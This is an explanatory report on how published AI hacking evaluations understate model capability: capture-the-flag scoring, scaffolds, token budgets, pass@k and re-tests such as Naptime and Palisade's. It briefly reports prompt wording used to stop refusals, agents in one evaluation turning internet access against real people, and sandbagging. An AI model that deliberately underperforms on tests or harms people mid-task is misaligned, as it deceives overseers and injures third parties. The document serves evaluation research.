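# How far published AI cyber assessments fall short of what the models can achieve

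## How an AI hacking test produces a score

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and run computer code. The same skill lets them search software for security weaknesses and break in through them. AI companies, governments and university researchers therefore test how well new models can hack. They put a model in a separate computer environment, give it security exercises and publish how many it completes, usually as a percentage.

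That percentage depends on both the model and the people who ran the test. A model does better with clear instructions, suitable software and enough time, and testers differ in how much of each they provide. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting the best performance out of a model after training. The elicitation gap is roughly the difference between a published score and the score the model would have achieved with more elicitation.

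### One task from start to finish

The standard exercise is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, which human security competitions also use. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind one or more weaknesses in a computer system, and a competitor shows that she got through by submitting it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 40 such tasks from four competitions for professionals. In one task, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), the target is a website that asks for a one-time code as well as a password. One of the site's files reveals a user name and password, and another contains a programming error that lets a visitor bypass the code check.

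The run starts with a prompt, the text that gives the model its task, which here is to capture the flag on a particular server. The prompt also lists the website's files. The model gets copies of these files to study, but they contain a dummy flag, and the real flag is only on the server.

A language model on its own produces nothing but text, so something has to carry its commands to a computer and bring back the results. Testers call this software the scaffold, or harness. The scaffold that Zhang and colleagues built connects the model to a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and then repeats three steps:

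$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$

$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

At turn *t* the model receives the memory *m* and writes a response *r*, which includes an action *a*, normally one command. The scaffold runs the command in the environment *s*, possibly changing it, and collects the output, called the observation *o*. It adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next turn. On MOTP, an agent (the usual word for a model with its scaffold) would spend its first turns reading files and its later ones sending requests to the server, trying something else whenever a request failed.

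The run stops when the model submits an answer or uses up its turns. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15. A short program then checks whether the real flag appears in the answer or in the output of the commands, and records 1 if it does and 0 if not. A model that found both faults but ran out of turns one command before the end gets a 0, the same as a model that never opened a file.

Partial credit partly addresses this. Zhang and colleagues also split MOTP into five questions, such as which file contains the login details, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered four of them, including the one asking for the flag. But the questions reveal part of the solution, so a guided score doesn't measure what the model would do alone.

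### The tester's choices

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together, and building a scaffold involves many decisions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models, often before their release, lists techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They range from better prompts and extra tools to set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. Leaving out any of these can make a model fail a task it is capable of completing.

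The prompt affects the score partly because developers train their models to refuse requests that look criminal, and a refusal scores 0 like any other failure. Zhang and colleagues ran into refusals in their early trials, but these became rare after they added a line telling the model that it was a cybersecurity expert doing a challenge. The wording also affects how the model approaches a task. In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) tried two prompting strategies with one model on a set of database tasks. Of the tasks that at least one strategy solved, only 57% were solved by both. Some of that difference is surely chance, but a tester who had tried only one strategy would have recorded failures on a number of tasks that the model could do.

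The tester next decides which tools to give the agent. An agent that can only send single commands will struggle with a program that waits for typed replies. More tools do not always help, though. Zhang and colleagues found that a fuller terminal and web search improved one model's results and worsened another's. Safety can also limit what a tester provides. AISI used to give some agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After agents in one evaluation used that access against real people, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened the controls, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

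The Cybench agent's memory was limited to its original prompt and its last three responses and observations. If a password appeared in the output of turn 2, the agent could no longer see it by turn 6 unless the model had copied it into its running notes. An agent that loses information this way may repeat work or abandon a correct approach.

A turn limit is one form of budget, which caps what a single attempt may use. Testers also cap time, money and tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The caps keep tests affordable and comparable, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, but they rest on the assumption that a larger budget would not have changed the result much. When that assumption is wrong, an attempt that would have succeeded with more budget is scored as a failure. When Zhang and colleagues limited OpenAI's o1-preview to 2,000 output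 tokens, it often returned an empty response, and they had to raise the limit to 32,768.

Token budgets vary widely. *Capture the Flags* (2026), an academic study, allowed 200,000 tokens per run. AISI caps its regular series of small tasks at 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time, and concedes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do. In joint work with the security company Irregular, it allowed up to 50 million, and it has given agents 100 million on its simulated networks, 500 times the academic figure. *CT0* (2026) argues that a Cybench score reported without its budget measures the budget as much as the model.

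*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends isolating the effect of a cap by taking finished runs and imposing a lower budget on them afterwards. The model and its commands stay the same, so any success that disappears is due to the cap alone. The study also found that on Cybench, extra budget typically gives a model more time to explore and more chances to recover from mistakes. A bigger budget does not guarantee a better score, however. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten models on CTF tasks and found that the models that used more tokens did not reliably do better.

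The number of answers an agent may submit also affects its score. In the original Cybench set-up, a wrong answer ended the run, whereas *Capture the Flags* let the agent submit three answers.

Testers usually take a model as its developer supplies it, without training it further. They therefore record a task as beyond the model even if the model failed it only because it lacked practice with the format or the tools. Someone with the right access could first train the model on many similar exercises, and it might then solve such tasks.

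### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers who allow several attempts often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, and

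$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, the probability that five attempts all fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Its pass@5, the probability that at least one of the five succeeds, is therefore about 67%.

In practice testers do not know *p* and have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives answers that are consistently too low. They proposed making a larger number of attempts, *n*, counting the successes, *c*, and computing

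$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* include at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 is 78%, compared with 67% under the simple formula.

Both versions assume independent attempts, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. They also apply to one task at a time, and an average score over many tasks doesn't show how much extra attempts would help. Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of tasks. If it has a one-in-five chance on every task, five attempts will raise the score to 67%. If instead it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, the score stays at 20% however many attempts it gets. A missing tool or a tight budget can easily produce the second pattern, since it blocks every attempt in the same way.

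A model's pass@5 score and its single-attempt score therefore measure different things, and a chart that mixes them is misleading. The right measure depends on the use. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success. For a customer who relies on an agent every day, Anthropic suggests a stricter measure, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

### Kinds of test, and who relies on them

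CTF sets like Cybench are collections of separate puzzles. In exploitation tests, the model receives a known flaw and has to build a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used one such test, ExploitBench. A cyber range is a simulated network of machines that the agent has to work its way through, as an intruder in a company would.

AISI began with public CTFs and moved towards its own ranges because, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), CTFs lack realism and complexity and poorly represent the monitoring that a defended network would have. A range also allows finer scoring. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI reports how many an agent completes as it uses more tokens.

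Four types of group publish assessments. Developers test their own models. Government institutes also test models, chiefly AISI in Britain and its American counterpart CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST. So do specialist contractors such as Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* ranged from small, well-defined challenges to the search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Academics do too, including the Stanford group behind Cybench and the Princeton group behind InterCode.

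Developers use the results to judge which safeguards a model needs before release. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI strengthened the training that makes the model refuse disallowed cyber requests, and set a more cautious boundary for accounts it considered higher-risk. AISI's findings inform the British government and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. When two OpenAI models broke through AISI's hardest range in December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Some decisions also depend on thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30%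 with 50 million. Judged on the 5% figure, the model could appear safely below a threshold that a 30% success rate would cross.

### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

An agent that retrieves a flag has shown that it can do so under the test's conditions, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, too little memory or too few tokens. The agent may also have been unlucky, since one with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Sometimes the task itself is broken, which Anthropic advises is the most likely explanation when a leading model fails every one of many trials.

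The December test shows how much a score can depend on the token limit. The range, Zero Energy, simulates a well-protected company network, and AISI did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens, a generous limit for the field, at least six of those successes would have counted as failures.

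Successes need checking too. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. Their success therefore proves that they can take over such a network from a foothold inside it, which is a narrower ability than AISI set out to test. Even so, AISI described its findings on the two models as "a floor, not a ceiling", in a passage that The Jakarta Post quoted in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

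GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows only that it did not solve the range with AISI's scaffold and budget. According to Help Net Security, AISI noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve results on the range. Sol's failures alone don't show whether any of these would have been enough for Sol to solve it.

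## What the elicitation gap is and how to express it

The elicitation gap is the achievable performance of a model minus its published score, with the same model and the same tasks on both sides:

$$G(a) = S^{*}(a) - S_{\text{pub}}$$

The published score, *S*<sub>pub</sub>, is the result the testers reported for their scaffold, budget and number of attempts. The achievable performance, *S*\*(*a*), is the best score that actor *a* could get from the model with a stated amount of money, time and skill. If an assessment reports 20% and a well-funded team could reach 50%, the gap for that team is 30 percentage points.

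Extra attempts count as effort only if the actor could make them. An intruder who gets locked out after one failure can't make the ten attempts that a pass@10 score allows.

### A different gap for each actor

The formula can't be evaluated until someone specifies *a*. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the output, and their access to computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attackers into five levels of capacity. Attackers at the top level have capacity comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on one operation with up to $1 billion.

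A single published score can overstate what one actor would get from a model and badly understate what another would. As an invented example, suppose a government institute tests a model with its safeguards disabled and a large token budget, and publishes a score of 20%. An ordinary user gets the public version, which refuses many requests, and a subscription with usage limits. She might score 10%, so her gap is minus 10 points. A funded criminal group can pay for more tokens and hire a programmer to adapt the scaffold to one kind of target, and might reach 35%. A state with hundreds of specialists might reach 60%.

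Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, expect testers to outperform amateurs but possibly not states, whose abilities are hard to assess because the information is classified. States may also have better training data. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities that no tester would have.

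A state that could elicit a model's full performance may not bother to. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to do the work itself than to get it from a model that is no better than its own staff. That changes once a model exceeds human ability or makes attacks possible on a much larger scale. Achievable performance is what an actor could get from a model, so someone assessing risk must also judge how much the actor would spend to get it.

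The amount of elicitation testers need to do also depends on which attacker they are concerned about. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for an unskilled attacker, but for a sophisticated one they ask for a thorough search through prompts, tools and scaffolds, plus further training of the model. If testers don't specify the attacker, readers can't tell whether the elicitation was adequate.

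### Whether retraining the model counts

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on selected examples. Unlike prompts and scaffolds, it changes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. One could object that this produces a different model, and that a higher score is then no evidence of what the original can do.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which is training that makes a model more reliable at behaviour already within its reach, from creation, which is training that extends that reach. Imitation of examples and training by reward can each do either, so the type of training is not enough to tell them apart. A higher score is not enough either, because a task that the original model failed several times may still have been within its reach.

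That distinction matters to a scientist who wants to know what the original model had learned. It matters less for assessing risk, because an attack does the victim the same harm even if the attacker had to teach the model a missing step. It makes sense to count retraining whenever the named actor could do it, and to state its cost. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, but to retrain a closed model, an outsider would have to steal the weights or use whatever fine-tuning service the developer sells.

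The rule still needs a limit on how much compute, or calculation, goes into further training. An actor who uses as much as the developer used to train the original model has in effect built a new one. Fine-tuning rarely comes near that point. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

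### Other reasons a score can mislead

A published score can differ from what matters to a reader for reasons unrelated to elicitation, such as the differences between exercises and real attacks. Goemans and colleagues call test exercises proxy tasks, and treat the claim that a model that fails them is harmless as an assumption that needs its own evidence. More elicitation cannot supply that evidence, because a team that closed the elicitation gap completely on a set of CTFs would still not know how the model would fare against a company whose security staff are watching. Exercises can also understate what a model could do, since a real network may offer routes that their designers never thought of.

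Progress between models causes more confusion, because the terms overlap. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, define a "publication elicitation gap" between the systems that academic papers test and the systems readers take them to be about. The concept covers both outdated models and poor elicitation. Their main figure, however, compares models on an index of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In the median of 12,668 papers, the tested model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, which is more than the 7.9 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. That is a distance between models, and it would remain if every paper had elicited its model perfectly. (Among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and used a model with an index score, the median was only 3.52 points.)

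Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several weak choices could compound. In their example, a poorer scaffold retains 53% of the performance, but they acknowledge that the comparison behind this figure also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. To measure the effect of elicitation, a tester has to keep the model the same and change only the elicitation effort.

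Then there is luck. Take a set of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, and an agent with a 20% chance on each. Its score on a single pass through the set has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{40}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

and the difference between two passes has a standard deviation of about 9. Two identical set-ups will quite often differ by 10 points. The problem gets worse when a team tries many set-ups and reports the best. With five that are all equally good, the best of the five scores will average about 27%, so the team appears to have found a gap of 7 points where there is none. Running the winning set-up again on tasks that played no part in choosing it removes this error.

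The last source of confusion is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, for instance because it has recognised a test of dangerous abilities. Goemans and colleagues separate this from what they call prosaic underelicitation, where the testers did not try hard enough. Both make the published score too low, but a larger budget or better tools will help a model that is trying and may do nothing for one that is sandbagging. The elicitation gap ordinarily means the prosaic kind, which includes refusals because they are open and testers can work around them.

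### Points, ratios and odds

Take the team that raises a score from 20% to 50%. The simplest description is a gain of 30 percentage points. The new score is also 2.5 times the old one. A third option uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 20% the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and at 50% they are 1, so the odds have risen fourfold. In general, with *p* for the lower score and *p*\* for the higher,

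$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p^{*}/(1-p^{*})}{p/(1-p)}$$

The three measures can rank the same set of gaps in quite different orders:

| Change in score | Percentage points | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20% to 50% | 30 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 60% to 90% | 30 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 11 |

Percentage points are easy to understand but don't show the starting level. A 3-point rise from 2% could include the first successes on tasks that no model had ever solved, while the same rise from 60% would be unremarkable. Scores near 100% also have little room to rise, and this ceiling effect makes strong models appear to gain less.

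A ratio makes small gains from a low base sound dramatic. A model that goes from 1% to 3% has tripled its score but still fails 97% of the time. Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. When a score rises from 20% to 50%, successes increase by a factor of 2.5, but failures fall from 80% to 50%, or by a little over a third.

The odds ratio avoids that problem, because counting failures instead of successes only changes it from 4 to 1/4. It also has no ceiling, which makes it better suited to comparing weak and strong models. However, people misread it. Quadrupling the odds from a 20% success rate gives a 50% success rate, not 80%. The odds ratio is also unstable when success rates are near 0% or 100%. On 40 tasks, going from 39 successes to 40 makes the odds infinite, and neither kind of ratio is defined for an agent that starts with no successes.

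All three are averages, so none shows which tasks improved. The agent may have solved new tasks, or it may have become more reliable on tasks it already solved occasionally. The difference matters to defenders because new kinds of attack may need new defences.

### Time horizons and months of progress

Researchers can also express a gap as a change in time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Researchers time people on a range of tasks, fit a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses the given rate.

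To convert a gain in score into a gain in horizon, we need to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose extra elicitation multiplies the odds of success by four on tasks of every length. The horizon becomes four times as long if doubling a task's length halves the model's odds, but only twice as long if doubling the length cuts the odds to a quarter. The gain probably also varies with task length. A bigger token budget, for example, should help most on long tasks, because short ones rarely use up their budget.

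This unit is appealing because "four hours of expert work instead of one" means more to most people than an odds ratio. But any errors in the human timings carry over into the figure. If a horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the set, estimating it also requires extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

Dividing by the pace of the field turns a horizon into months of progress. If a gap multiplies the horizon by *R*, and horizons double every *d* months, then

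$$\text{months of progress} = d \times \log_2 R$$

A fourfold gain is two doublings, or 12 months if horizons double every six months. This gives a defender a rough idea of how soon ordinary testing of newer models would reach the level that extra effort can reach today. But the same gain equals only six months if horizons double every three, so the gap appears to shrink whenever the field speeds up. Some of the measured progress also comes from testers improving their scaffolds over the years rather than from better models.

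### Equivalent training compute

In its protocol for elicitation experiments, AISI says research indicates that the improvements from elicitation are comparable to those from increasing training compute by five to twenty times. The numbers match those of Davidson and colleagues, who converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it, so that they could compare techniques that different researchers had tried on different tests. They call this measure the compute-equivalent gain.

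The calculation starts with a model trained with compute *C* that scores *p*. With a new technique, such as a better prompt or a search tool, the same model scores *p*\*. The researcher then estimates *C*′, the compute needed to train a model that would score *p*\* without the technique. The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues used only results from other papers, looking for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. One was Toolformer, a small model that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, despite having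 a translation tool.

Where no such pair existed, they drew a line through the scores of models of different sizes. In one case, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher on a mathematics test. A better method of checking answers added about 8 points. If scores rise evenly with each multiplication of compute, that is worth

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times the compute. The answer depends heavily on the slope of the line. Applied to the rise from 20% to 50%, the method gives a gain of 10 if every tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, and 100 if it adds 15. When training compute barely helps on a test, even a modest improvement yields an enormous figure. One of their estimates came out at 1.2 million, and they regarded some of these values as implausibly high.

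The choice of models matters too. For chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, Davidson and colleagues first found gains of more than 9 on several tests. Those results came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had seen too little training data for its size. That made extra compute look less useful than it was, and so inflated the gain. With a different family of models they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. (On the eighth the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate meant nothing.)

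Davidson and colleagues reported that most of the techniques they studied gained more than 5 and that many gained more than 20. AISI's phrase also turns these two thresholds into a range, but 20 was not an upper limit, and Toolformer's translation results fell below 5.

More important here, none of the tests involved hacking. They covered factual questions, mathematics, programming and general language tasks, on models from 2023 or earlier. The closest to hacking was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. An elaborate scaffold let GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 with basic prompting on HumanEval, a gain above 10, at roughly 80 times the running cost.

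The method also would not transfer easily to cyber tasks. Without a scaffold, a model fails an interactive CTF however much compute went into its training, so no value of *C*′ exists. Davidson and colleagues say that the measure is not meaningful for many agent scaffolds and suggest comparing two scaffolds with each other. Until someone does that on cyber tasks, the range of five to twenty is evidence that elicitation can matter a great deal in general, but it is of little use for estimating the gap in hacking.

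### Why a measured gap is a lower bound

Suppose a second team takes the model with the published score of 20%, works harder and gets 50%. The gap is then at least 30 points for any actor who can match that team's effort. It may be larger, because the team can't have tried everything. A plateau in the scores would show only that the team's current techniques had stopped helping. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have fully elicited a model's abilities.

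In one test of whether models could exploit a common type of memory error, GPT-4 Turbo originally succeeded on 5% of the tasks. With a new scaffold, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The measured elicitation gap is therefore 66 percentage points if the model gets one attempt and 95 if it gets several.

The bound holds only if the higher score is valid. A lucky run or a test flaw that reveals an answer to the agent can inflate that score. The bound also applies only to actors at least as capable as the team that set it, so a lone amateur using the model may score far below 50%.

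This last point offers a way to get an upper bound. A model that scored 20% has a gap of at most 80 points, because no score can exceed 100%, but a more useful bound requires evidence about how well untried attempts would do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes what it calls human-bounding elicitation, in which a team of testers stands in for the attackers. If the testers are more capable than the attackers, the attackers should do no better. Its example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled.

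The comparison works only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. When someone publishes a better scaffold, attackers can use it and the old bound may no longer hold. A developer can repeat the test and, if the result is alarming, withdraw access to a model it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has released. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

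*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer must show to argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, and the developer must show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities. The model must also keep failing as it learns or as people modify it while it is in use. A bound on the elicitation gap needs much the same evidence, except that the tasks are fixed and the ceiling can be a score above zero. The hardest part is showing that the fine-tuning was good enough. An attacker with better training data could get a better result, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds low enough to allow for such gains.

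A statistical estimate is easier to obtain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks at many models built with similar amounts of compute and estimates the performance the best of them reach after further training. A model well below that level probably has room to improve. But the estimate reflects what developers have achieved so far, so a well-resourced attacker with a new technique or private data could exceed it.

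## Re-testing the same models with better scaffolds

The rise from 5% to 100% on memory errors comes from Project Naptime. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, described the project in June 2024. That December, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 95% on a set of hacking exercises where earlier publications had reported 29%, 40% and 72%. The claim that published assessments underestimate AI models originated with these two results, and *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) uses them as its two examples.

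In both cases the later team changed the scaffold and allowed more attempts, and in places it also changed the tasks, the scoring or the model. The published tables are detailed enough to separate most of these effects.

### Project Naptime and Meta's CyberSecEval 2

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests from Meta. In some of them, a model reads a program of about 100 lines and has to supply an input that exploits a flaw in it. Most of the programs were generated at random so that no model could have memorised the answers.

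The buffer overflow tests use programs that copy input into a buffer that may be too small. The model has to find an input that overflows the buffer and changes a particular value elsewhere in memory. It scores 0.5 for changing the value at all and 1.0 for changing it to what the program requires. Google's "advanced memory corruption" tests cover a wider range of memory errors. In these, the model passes if it crashes the program.

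GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests and 0.16 on the memory corruption tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that no model did very well and that models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, thought that Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. Its prompt contained the whole program and told the model to reply with an answer in a fixed format and nothing else. The model could not reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss, all of which a human researcher would expect to do. They proposed five principles for a fairer test:

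- The model should have room to reason at length.
- It should be able to interact with the program and learn from the result.
- It should have specialised tools, designed so that they don't overwhelm it.
- Software should check each solution automatically and with certainty.
- The tester should run several independent attempts, because models proved poor at weighing several hypotheses within one.

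Naptime puts these principles into practice with four tools. A code browser shows the model any part of the program and where other parts refer to it. A Python tool does exact calculations and builds inputs. A debugger runs the program and lets the model inspect its state at chosen points. With the fourth tool, the reporter, the model either claims success, which the system then checks, or gives up. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. (Naptime later grew into Big Sleep, a system that looks for flaws in real software.)

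### Which models and how many attempts

Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task, so their tables show how much of the improvement more attempts would have brought anyway. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test | Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
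| Memory corruption | Meta's prompt, improved crash detection | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption | Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, corrected tasks | Meta's prompt, improved crash detection | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, corrected tasks | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The buffer overflow result is solid. GPT-4 Turbo needed ten attempts to get a perfect score with Naptime, but it reached 0.71 with one, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt got it only to 0.20. That 0.20 consists entirely of half marks, so the model never fully solved a task with Meta's prompt in Google's runs.

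The rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption is harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with 20 attempts, but the 0.24 came from a different model. In *exploit tests*, Meta's file of scores by model, only Mistral Small's score of 0.236 rounds to 0.24. The comparison therefore seems to be between the best old score and the best new score, not between two scores from the same model.

The rise is larger for GPT-4 Turbo alone, from 0.16 to 0.76, but not all of it comes from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also added AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes memory errors reliably cause crashes. This doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32 with no change to the prompt, so that part of the gain is better described as a correction to the scoring than as elicitation.

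They also noticed that many of the generated programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash, so they removed it and ran the tests again. On the corrected tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with Meta's set-up, 0.26 with improved crash detection, 0.32 with 20 attempts and 0.55 with 20 attempts and Naptime. Of the 0.43 gain, the improved crash detection accounts for 0.14, the extra attempts for 0.06 and Naptime for 0.23. On a single attempt, Naptime added only 0.06 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with it than without.

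Weaker models gained less. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand believe that a model must be fairly capable to use the tools, since it has to request the code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, all within one attempt.

However, part of the weakness came from the prompt. Naptime's instructions, like Meta's, did not mention that the task required exploiting a flaw. When the team added one sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Naptime's published scores therefore also understated what the models could do. Allowing 32 steps instead of 16 also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the uncorrected memory tests from 0.60 to 0.76.

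Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) acknowledges that the benchmark gave the model a single prompt and no tools, and that Naptime had shown how tools and scaffolding could improve the results. It still used the old method to report that Llama 3 405B had beaten GPT-4 Turbo by 22%. That method is a reasonable way to compare models under equal conditions, though a ranking could change if one model makes better use of tools than another, but it is a poor basis for judging how dangerous a model is. In a separate test of autonomous hacking, Meta ran Llama 3 without advanced prompting and warned that more skilled users might do better, but still rated the risk as low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities".

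Naptime did not refute Meta's practical conclusion. Glazunov and Brand wrote that these tools needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to security researchers' daily work. They pointed out that such tests always contain a bug that the program's input can reach, whereas much real security research consists of working out where to look. Naptime did show that Meta's score was far too low for those tasks, which was a good reason to distrust any conclusion based on the score alone.

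### Palisade's re-test of InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 exercises from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. When Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Google DeepMind later reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and EnIGMA reached 72 of 100 with a scaffold that let the agent use interactive programs such as debuggers. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported 81 of 85 after a few weeks of work on prompts and tools, and concluded that the earlier studies had not brought out the models' full abilities.

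These percentages have different denominators. Palisade left out 15 tasks: 12 needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. These are sensible exclusions, but they raise the percentage before anyone improves the agent. Palisade's baseline for GPT-4 is also 40 solved tasks, which is 47% of 85. EnIGMA's 72 would be somewhere between 67% and 85% on the smaller set, depending on how many of the excluded tasks it had solved. One category, binary exploitation, shrank from four tasks to one, so Palisade's 100% there rests on a single success. (Google DeepMind's denominator is uncertain too. The list of exclusions that Palisade attributes to it would leave 78 tasks, not 81.)

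Palisade did not re-test Gemini 1.0, so the gap between 29% and 95% also includes the difference between Google's model and OpenAI's. The final result of 81 came from two models, with GPT-4o carrying out the work and the newer o1-preview writing the plan. When GPT-4o did both jobs, it solved 79.

| Model | Scaffold | Attempts | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | InterCode's, 10 turns | 1 | 40 (47%) |
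| GPT-4 | InterCode's, 10 turns | 10 | 53 (62%) |
| GPT-4o | InterCode's, 10 turns | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| GPT-4o | InterCode's, 10 turns | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| GPT-4o | ReAct&Plan, 30 turns | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| GPT-4o, planning by o1-preview | ReAct&Plan, 30 turns | 5 | 81 (95%) |

Only the GPT-4o rows measure an elicitation gap. GPT-4o solved 17 more tasks with nine extra attempts, and another 36 with the new scaffold and half as many attempts. Barring luck, the scaffold would have added even more with an equal number of attempts. It raised GPT-4o's odds of solving a task from about even to about 13 to 1.

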